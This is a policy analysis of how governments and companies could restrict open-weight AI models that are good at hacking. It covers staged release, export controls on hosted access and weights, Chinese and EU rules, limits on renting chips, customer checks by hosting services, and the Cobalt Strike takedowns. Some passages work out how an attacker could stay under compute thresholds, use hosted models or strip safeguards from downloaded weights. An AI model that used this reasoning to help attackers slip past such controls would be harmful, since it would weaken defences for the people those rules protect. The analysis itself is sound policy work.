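Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose a tiered scheme in which developers could share a capable model more widely as the evidence of its safety improved. Developers would withhold the model or restrict access while there was a credible threat of misuse, and would publish it in full only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced. A release would go ahead only if the test results supported it, whereas Z.ai ran its tests when it had already scheduled the release.

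AISI's version, staged deployment, adds monitoring at every stage. A developer might first let a few partners use the model on its servers, then all its customers, and publish the weights only if neither group's use raised concern. The developer can see how people use the model in the early stages, but a patient attacker would behave well or stay away until he could download it. A trial period without problems is therefore weak evidence of how people will use the model after its weights are published.

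It is harder to decide what evidence would be enough to release a model that is good at hacking. If users can always remove its safeguards, its developer may never be able to show that it is safe, so the scheme would amount to a ban above some level of skill. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make such models safer. For hacking, preparation mostly means patching, so a developer could release the model once enough users had installed fixes for the flaws it can find, instead of announcing a date in advance.

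A scheme like this also needs more than one developer to follow it. Özcan and colleagues complain that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can freely release a similar one with hardly any testing. The first company loses users and reputation, and attackers get the capability anyway, so the discussion soon turns to law.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

American law has so far addressed the problem with export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which is why the June 2026 order against Anthropic applied to foreign residents and the company's foreign staff.

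The order used a broader idea of an export than usual, because the weights never left Anthropic's control. A customer in Toronto sends text to Anthropic's service and gets text back. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export controls regulate transfers across borders, while models like these stay in the United States and their capabilities are available worldwide.

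Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied on a second power besides the 2018 export law. This power lets the department require a particular company to get a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both powers already existed, but Mayer Brown calls it novel to apply them to an AI model and to treat access to the model as an export.

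No court seems to have settled the matter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls within weeks, which may leave a judge with nothing to decide. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access counts as an export, Commerce could regulate a wide range of cloud services that dual-use controls have historically not covered. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that because the order was a letter to one company, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

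### Why published weights escape

The United States once wrote a general rule on weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added an export control on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The control exempted weights that their developer had "published", a legal term that roughly means making them available to the public without limits on passing them on. Many open-weight models would count as published, depending on their licences.

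An American company that had trained a model above that threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a data centre in a restricted country, but it could have put them on a public website without one, and anyone in that country could then have downloaded them. The exemption makes sense for ordinary technical information, because a government gains little by controlling what everybody can already read, but for a hacking model it lifts the control at the moment every attacker can get the weights.

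The rule never took effect in practice. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally withdrew it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule mainly about chips. The United States now appears to have no standing export rule aimed at model weights, though Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June.

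A stricter American rule would not bind a company like Z.ai, which trains its models in China and publishes them from there. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, the same month the order kept Anthropic's two best models switched off. American officials have therefore considered measures against people they can regulate. Lawfare reports proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". American businesses could find Chinese models harder to use as a result, but a criminal who already has a copy can ignore such measures.

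Export law is also poorly suited to American open-weight models. Just Security argues that export controls would require developers to verify their users' identities, which would end open access. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States, where downloading a model from an American company is not an export.

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint requires someone who can still refuse access, such as a company that holds unpublished weights, runs a hosted model or sells advanced chips. The Commerce Department used hosted access as a chokepoint in June and turned to chips in November.

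### Could the government license publication?

Congress could control American open-weight models directly by requiring a licence to publish their weights. The licence's legality would depend partly on whether publishing weights is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they speak.

The closest precedent is the regulation of encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in 2000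 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers can read code but nobody can read billions of numbers. Weights look more like the working parts of a machine than like a text. But researchers publish them so that others can study them, and releasing a model may be the most useful way for a scientist to communicate a result. Even if a court decided that weights are speech, it could still uphold a narrow restriction on their use.

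Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because if Congress left out these protections and a court later ruled that weights are speech, it could strike down the whole regime, possibly while a dangerous model was awaiting a decision.

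American courts have required such protections in other licensing schemes. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case. The same rule for weights would give Commerce a short deadline to approve a release or ask a judge to block it. The June order would fall far short of that standard.

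These protections would also make a licensing office's work harder. The testing before Fable 5's launch missed the technique that Amazon's researchers found. An office that had to prove danger within a few weeks would probably approve some models whose abilities were discovered only later, when it could no longer withdraw the weights. Earlier access for testers would help, since the time limit could start after the audit.

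### What China proposes

The models that worry Washington come mostly from companies that Beijing can regulate. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

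- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is "global leading", meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model met the first test and four met the second, including Kimi K3. Z.ai had no released model above two trillion parameters. The third test is the vaguest and could cover the most models, because a top-ten place for one specialised skill might be enough. An independent ranking that put GLM-5.3 near the top for finding flaws might therefore bring it under the rule, even though it is too small for the second test.

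The draft also has separate rules for hacking. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure or core government systems, if the technology meets certain thresholds. Exporting AI that helps find vulnerabilities would require a licence. The ministries would therefore have to distinguish attack from defence in models that can do both, as providers of closed models do when they check requests.

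It is uncertain how far these controls would restrict open-weight releases. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, says that companies releasing open-source AI would get automatic licences, in effect "immediate approval upon filing". Technology that is already public would be exempt. If approval really is automatic, licensing would let Beijing record each release but not block it, except where the outright bans apply. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

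Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says this includes licensing weights for use abroad. It is unclear whether posting weights on a public website also counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could be meant to cover open releases.

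Ding and Anderson connect Beijing's draft proposal with the reduced hacking skills of recent Chinese models and with Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest Qwen. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to withhold its best model. But if Ding and Anderson are right, the draft has already affected Chinese releases in a way no American order could.

Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor after release, it also recommends clear documentation and warnings for the people who build on them.

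| | Access to a hosted model | Publication of weights | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce treated it as an export in June | No standing export rule; the 2025 control exempted published weights | 2025 control formally withdrawn |
| China | The draft excludes many model services | A licence for the most capable models, said to be automatic for open-source releases | Draft; advance registration in force |
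| European Union | Safety measures before release | The same measures, with more weight on documentation | Voluntary code supporting the AI Act |

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* explains that some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for copying from American ones. More than 70 companies responded with a letter in July 2026. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", as CBS News reports, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations backed an industry letter, which may be the same one with more signatures.

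Their best premise is that attackers will have advanced AI whatever Washington does, so defenders need comparable models, as Hugging Face did that month. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to countries without a leading AI developer, partly as a hedge against another order like June's. Just Security adds that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models.

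Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but argues that this doesn't justify exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. A government could require a full-access audit before every release and still prohibit very few releases. Defenders also don't always need public weights. A provider could give verified investigators a hosted model that doesn't refuse their requests, though they would still depend on the provider.

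Amodei replied that open weights may well make safeguards harder to develop. The fact that best supports him is that users can't remove a safeguard from a hosted model. The developer can see it fail and repair it for every user on the same day, as Anthropic did with the new classifier in June. Z.ai can publish a better safeguard for GLM-5.3, but people who want to misuse the model won't install it.

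Researchers outside the large companies, however, cannot study safeguards without weights. AISI itself credits open-weight models with allowing many more people to test them, and its filtering experiment with EleutherAI and Oxford depended on retraining models to see which defences held. Open weights may therefore help people invent safeguards while making those safeguards harder to enforce. Amodei's wording is cautious, and his company sells access to closed models. Many of the letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which defends open weights, describes a familiar business strategy of making one product cheap to increase demand for another.

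Auditing models before release could partly satisfy both sides. Most open models would stay legal, as the companies want, and a government would have grounds to block a model whose dangers its developer couldn't control after release. The two sides would still disagree about what to do when an American model fails the audit and an equally capable Chinese model is already available. Blocking the American model would then deny attackers almost nothing, but blocking the first model to reach a new level of capability could give defenders months to prepare.

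The argument in Washington is partly about trade, which makes such a rule harder to design. Truth on the Market calls trade the more plausible case against open weights, and quotes Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". A restriction written to punish copying would apply to a harmless Chinese model trained on Claude's answers but leave an American company free to publish a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos does.

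## Restricting computing power, hosting and hacking tools

An attacker who has downloaded GLM-5.3 still needs computers to run it on and conventional hacking tools to use with it. A government could restrict those too. Restricting an item works best if it is scarce, suppliers can refuse to provide it, and attackers have no substitute. Advanced chips are scarce and few companies sell them, but an attacker needs so few that the current American rule hardly affects him. Companies that host open-weight models can turn customers away, but a determined customer can then host the model himself. Hacking tools are the hardest to restrict because many of the best ones are free to copy.

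### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it was unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule intended to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

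The rule took effect on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to the companies that supply and run the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies from restricted countries. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

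Chip suppliers have to find out who their data-centre customers serve. BIS expects them to obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. A data centre also needs permission if it starts serving restricted companies after buying the chips, and those already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a company can't avoid the rule by having a customer in an unrestricted country train the model for it.

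According to National Law Review, the rule as written doesn't cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it.

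### Why one attacker stays below the threshold

BIS measures a chip's processing performance by multiplying the operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 chips. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, and the share of the threshold that one server uses is

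8 × 15,832 / 12,000,000 = 1.06%.

GLM-5.3 can run on a single server. Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion parameters. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, calculates that the model needs about 743 gigabytes of memory in its standard form, which stores each parameter in one byte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes. Users have also made compressed versions that store each parameter in half a byte and fit on four H200s, though compression can make a model less accurate.

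| Use | Chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GLM-5.3, or GLM-5.3-Flash | 4 H200 | 0.5% |
| Full GLM-5.3 | 8 H200 | 1.1% |
| Full GLM-5.3, reading up to a million tokens at once | 8 B200 | 2.4% |
| AgentFlow's search for flaws in Chrome | 192, assumed to be H100s | 25% |
| Chips needed to exceed the threshold | 758 H100 or H200 | 100% |

In late November, Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for a server with eight H200s. Each of Epoch AI's successful Firefox attacks used $1,000 of computing, enough to rent one of these servers for about 26 hours. An attacker could rent 94 of them around the clock, for about $2.6 million a month, and stay below the threshold.

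Many attackers fall outside the rule however much computing they rent. It wouldn't cover the hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies, because it applies to companies from restricted countries and Ethiopia isn't on Katten's list of those. For attackers who work for a Chinese or Russian company, the rule's effect depends on how BIS adds up the computing. Katten describes the threshold as applying to what a data centre provides to one restricted company, while National Law Review's wording suggests that BIS would add up what it provides to all of them. On the second reading, a restricted company that rents one server could be affected because a hundred others do the same. Even then, the data centre or its supplier would apply for a licence, and the rule is mainly about who the customers are and how much computing they get, rather than whether they use it for attacks.

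BIS could lower the threshold to a single server. Suppliers and data centres would then have to find out who owns every business that rents one, and most of those businesses would be doing ordinary work. A criminal could still use a company registered in an unrestricted country, or rent the server in the United States.

### What the rule could do to future models

The rule makes more sense as a way to slow the training of new models, because training needs far more computing power than running a finished model. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS's stated aim of hindering companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

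Developers do much of their training with 16-bit numbers. At that length, 12 million units of performance equal 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second. Suppose training uses 40% of what the chips could do in theory, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which China's draft export rule would require a licence, would then take

10²⁶ / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years.

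A Chinese developer therefore couldn't train a model of that size on foreign chips while staying below the threshold, but it could still train a smaller one. GLM-5.3 uses about 39 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter used per token. Training a similar model on 20 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, would take 6 × 39 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about six months on the same chips.

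Z.ai credits post-training for all of GLM-5.3's gains, and post-training may need less computing power than training a new base model. The model card doesn't give the amount of computing power Z.ai used. If Z.ai could have done the post-training with fewer than 758 H100s, the rule wouldn't have prevented the jump in exploit writing that worried Anthropic.

Chinese developers can also use Chinese-made chips, and Katten notes that BIS considers applications to sell some lower-performance American chips to China case by case. Other chips may reach China illegally. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. To make smuggling harder, the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company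 or belongs to one.

If the rule does slow Chinese developers, it will lengthen the open-weight lag and give defenders more time to install fixes. This would help only with future models, because attackers already have GLM-5.3. But defenders who rely on Chinese open-weight models would wait longer for better ones. The rule also limits computing for all large AI work by the companies it covers, except systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese company training a model to translate documents could need the same licence as one training a model to write exploits.

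### Customer checks by hosting services

Anyone who needs a large model for only an hour or two a day has a strong reason to buy access from a service rather than run the model privately. Spheron estimated in August that GLM-5.3 would cost about $61 per million tokens produced on a rented server, compared with $4.40 through Z.ai's own service. A service can charge less because it shares each server among many customers. Spheron's estimate assumes a fairly slow server, so an attacker who kept one busy with dozens of agents at once might pay much less than $61.

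A service that sells a model's answers receives every request, so it could control access to an open-weight model much as Anthropic and OpenAI control access to theirs. It could verify customers, block requests for exploits, keep records and close accounts. But other services can offer the same weights. According to GMI Cloud's *Where to Run GLM-5 Inference in the Cloud*, ten outside providers were already hosting GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model. An attacker refused by one provider can try the other nine, and a provider that adds checks may lose honest customers to competitors that don't. Checks would therefore be more effective if the law required them of every provider, although the law might not be enforceable against providers abroad.

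An attacker can also rent a bare server and install the model on it. The cloud company knows who is paying and how long the server runs, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer's programs are doing.

| How the attacker runs the model | Who could refuse him | What that company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Through a service that sells the model's answers | The service | Who pays, and every request and answer |
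| On a rented server | The cloud company | Who pays and how much computing they use, but not normally their requests |
| On machines he owns | The seller, before the purchase | Nothing after delivery |

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It did so partly because foreign hackers had been using rented American servers. The department had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed a year later. Such a rule could have covered computing inside the United States, which the November chip rule does not cover.

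Export rules already require some checks on people who use chips remotely. When BIS changed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers there to screen their remote users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the requirement covers cloud companies that rent the chips out. BIS also requires applicants to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. These checks are meant to keep chips from foreign militaries and blacklisted companies, so a hacker who was on no list could pass them.

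Spheron reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires a company selling access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if it has had more than $10 billion in revenue over the past 12 months. Few hosting companies are that large, and GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard open-source licence without this condition. The review could improve security at the biggest hosts, but an attacker can choose a smaller one.

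Spheron's advertising suggests how light the checks on rented servers can be. The company bills by the minute after the first 20, requires no contract, and promises customers a working server in under two minutes. A cloud company could check a payment card automatically in that time, but it couldn't examine whether the customer had permission to attack anything. By comparison, Anthropic aims to take two weeks to decide on an application for Red Team Access.

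Even a thorough identity check would miss attackers who use stolen accounts or front companies. It would also have no effect on copies that people run on their own machines. Z.ai's model card listed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Some of those may be repeat downloads by the same company, but the total shows that copies are already widespread. A well-funded group can buy a suitable server and run the model where no provider can see it.

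Customer checks would still catch some careless attackers. The hacker in Addis Ababa took so little care to hide that he might well have rented a hosted model in his own name. Investigators could then have used the provider's records to link him to particular attacks. Attackers who wanted to avoid the checks would have to pay more for a private server and learn to run it.

The same checks could harm defenders. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models in July because closed ones refused to help it investigate a break-in. If every hosting service applied similar filters to GLM-5.3, a company in that position would have to run the model itself, which many small companies couldn't do in the middle of an attack. A service could reduce this problem by checking identity and keeping records without blocking requests. This would stop fewer attacks, but defenders could still use the model to investigate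 them.

### Export controls on hacking tools

Governments tried to restrict hacking software long before they worried about AI models. In 2013, the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls added an entry on "intrusion software". They were responding to companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, which used them to spy on journalists and dissidents.

The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The countries controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The control on knowledge caused the most trouble for researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to explain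 to that company how an exploit for it works, and under the 2013 text that explanation could need an export licence.

The legal uncertainty affected research even before the United States adopted the entry. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its support for a phone-hacking contest in Japan, where researchers would have demonstrated new flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. The company was concerned about the legal difficulty of taking the findings out of the country.

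In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States issued its own version of the controls in 2021 and put it into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The US version allows most exports for security work without a licence but still limits sales to certain governments. The delay suggests that governments should write exemptions for defenders into any new control from the start, including one on AI hacking tools.

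It is harder to tell whether the entry reduced the spyware trade. The controls gave governments a way to act against a supplier, and in 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a surveillance company. But Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Israeli spyware company NSO Group went on selling to governments for years. China isn't a member either, so a new entry on AI models would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot.

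The Wassenaar lists also exempt software in the public domain, meaning software whose makers have put no restrictions on passing it on. The withdrawn American control on model weights similarly exempted published weights. A harness sold to governments for breaking into phones could fall under the 2013 entry if its makers specially designed it for that purpose. The entry would probably not cover the same harness if its makers published it freely. Nor would it cover a general coding agent like Claude Code, because Anthropic designed it for ordinary programming, even though the company also used it with Mythos to find zero-days.

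### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Private companies can sometimes act against a particular tool without a new law. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use after breaking into a network. It puts a small program on each machine they control, and that program runs commands sent from their server. This lets them imitate an intruder who moves from one machine to another. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, vets buyers, but criminals have long used older copies with the licence check removed. In 2023, Microsoft linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

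In March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, obtained an American court order against people using the unlicensed copies. The order relied partly on copyright and let the three organisations disrupt the servers that controlled infected machines. In June 2024, police in several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, reported 690 instances of the software to internet companies in 27 countries. The companies took down 593 within a week.

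Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It said that copies in the United States now stayed online for less than a week, on average, after detection. Fortra sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the campaign worked. Attacks may have fallen by less than 80%, because some attackers may have hidden their copies better and others may have changed tools.

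Attackers had other tools to switch to. One was Sliver, a free, open-source program with many of the same functions as Cobalt Strike. The American security company Bishop Fox wrote it for its own testers and published it. British and American agencies reported in May 2021 that Russian foreign intelligence had used Sliver. In August 2022 Microsoft reported that state hackers and ransomware gangs were adopting it, sometimes to replace Cobalt Strike. Both reports came before the court order, so the order can't have started the move. A likelier cause is that defenders had become good at recognising Cobalt Strike. The later takedowns gave attackers another reason to switch, but the published counts don't show how many did.

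The campaign could still have been worthwhile. Some criminals lost servers in the middle of attacks, and those who switched had to learn a new tool. Defenders had to learn about it too, since their security software might detect Cobalt Strike's traffic but miss Sliver's. The campaign would have made no difference to a group like GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025, because it relied mostly on open-source tools.

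### How AI models differ from hacking tools

The Cobalt Strike campaign depended on finding the copies. Cobalt Strike servers have to accept connections from the machines they control, so researchers can find many of the servers by scanning the internet. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server doesn't have to expose the model to anyone, so defenders can't find it by scanning, though they may notice the attack.

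Fortra could also go to court because it had never allowed the criminals to use its software. Z.ai, by contrast, lets the public use GLM-5.3, subject to the condition for very large hosting companies and any other limits in its licence. A closed-model developer whose weights had been stolen would be closer to Fortra's position. It could ask a court to make hosting services remove the copies, which would stop the easiest ways of using them, but it could do little about a copy on an attacker's own machine.

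Substitutes are much harder to make for models than for hacking tools. A small team of programmers can write a tool like Sliver, while a model like GLM-5.3 requires a lot of chips, data and expertise. Attackers can often switch to a free hacking tool the same week a government or company restricts the one they were using, but when a developer restricts a new closed model, they may have to wait months for an equally capable open-weight one. The history of Cobalt Strike is therefore a better guide to what happens once a comparable model is free to download than to the months before.

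Capable models also weaken the case for restricting conventional tools. If an attacker can't get Cobalt Strike and his victim's security software recognises Sliver, he could ask GLM-5.3 to help him write a replacement that nobody has seen before.

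## Who is responsible for an assembled system

Honest companies that assemble hacking tools from open parts need to know who should check how dangerous those tools are, even though criminals who build the same kind of tool will ignore the question. Suppose a twelve-person security firm in Rotterdam downloads GLM-5.3, writes a harness for it and connects several open-source scanners. The tool looks for flaws in software and tests each one by trying to exploit it. The firm uses it on its own programs for a few months and then starts selling it.

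Suppose also that the tool writes working exploits for 40 of 100 known flaws, while GLM-5.3 in a plain harness writes them for 8. Under European law as of early December 2026, Z.ai may have to assess the model, but it is unclear whether anyone has to assess the more capable tool.

### What the model's developer must do

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and supplies it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its weights for download in the EU is a provider wherever its offices are. Z.ai would therefore be the provider of GLM-5.3. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

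A provider must do much more if its model carries "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Throughout the model's life, the provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. Riegler and colleagues note that the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability.

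The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations for each of the 39 billion parameters it uses per token, GLM-5.3's training would cross the line after

10²⁵ / (6 × 39 billion) ≈ 43 trillion tokens.

If Z.ai used fewer training operations than the threshold, GLM-5.3 would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though Anthropic found it close to Mythos Preview. The Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities. Even then, Z.ai could test the model only in the harnesses it had, so its results would be a lower bound on what the Rotterdam firm might get out of it.

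### The one-third threshold

The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

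The firm's harness sends text to GLM-5.3 and acts on the replies. It doesn't change the weights or use any training computation, so Riegler and colleagues conclude that this route can't apply to whoever builds a harness. Counting the computation a harness uses while running would hardly help. AgentFlow's seven-day search for Chrome flaws took about 4.6 × 10²² operations, or 1.4% of the default threshold, if its 192 chips were H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed.

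The threshold can also miss people who retrain a model. When the original developer improves a model through post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. If an outside company had made the same improvement with a tenth of the original computing power, it would have stayed well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, but the company would have had little warning.

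The Rotterdam firm could take on all of a model provider's duties in one case. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. The twelve-person firm could then have to assess systemic risk because of the developer's licence terms, regardless of how good its harness was.

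### While the firm keeps the tool to itself

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which include the software that makes a model usable. The firm's tool is such a system. Riegler and colleagues argue that a harness builder may escape these rules by using the tool only internally, because the duties begin when a system is placed on the market or put into service. But the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, which weakens this argument. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists exclusions for scientific research and for testing before a system reaches the market. Those might cover the trial on 100 flaws, but probably not months of routine work on the firm's own programs.

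The firm is therefore probably the provider of an AI system even before it sells a copy. That makes little difference unless the system is "high-risk". This classification depends mainly on what a system is for, and the tool's 40 exploits don't count towards it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and safety components of power and water networks. A recital to the Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the category to AI agents that carry out linked actions, but only where those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

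Article 25 of the Act, as amended, moves a provider's duties to anyone further along the supply chain who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*). The firm has done none of these. It combined a model and some scanners into a tool that probably isn't high-risk.

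Article 25 could matter once the firm has customers. If an electricity company bought the tool and let it disconnect parts of the grid whenever it found an exploitable flaw, this new purpose might make the system high-risk and the electricity company its provider. The Rotterdam firm would then have to hand over technical documentation, explain the tool's known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

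### When the firm starts selling

Selling the tool would make the firm a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024). Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 (NASK, *EU Regulation 2024/2847*, 2024). Article 13(5) of the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free software, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. If one of the scanners contained a backdoor, the firm couldn't simply blame the scanner's author.

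Riegler and colleagues cite this article as evidence that the law already makes the company that assembles a product responsible for the whole. The article does make the company responsible, but for protecting the product and its users from weak parts, whereas the worry about an exploit tool is the harm it can do to everyone else. A tool that wrote 40 exploits and was impossible to break into would satisfy Article 13(5). The company might also avoid the regulation by selling the tool purely as a web service, since the regulation covers remote services only where a product needs them to work.

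The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation for harm. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it is legally a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the danger, regardless of how much computing power it used. A harness that raises a model's score from 8 to 40 might qualify. The firm would in any case be the manufacturer of the tool it wrote.

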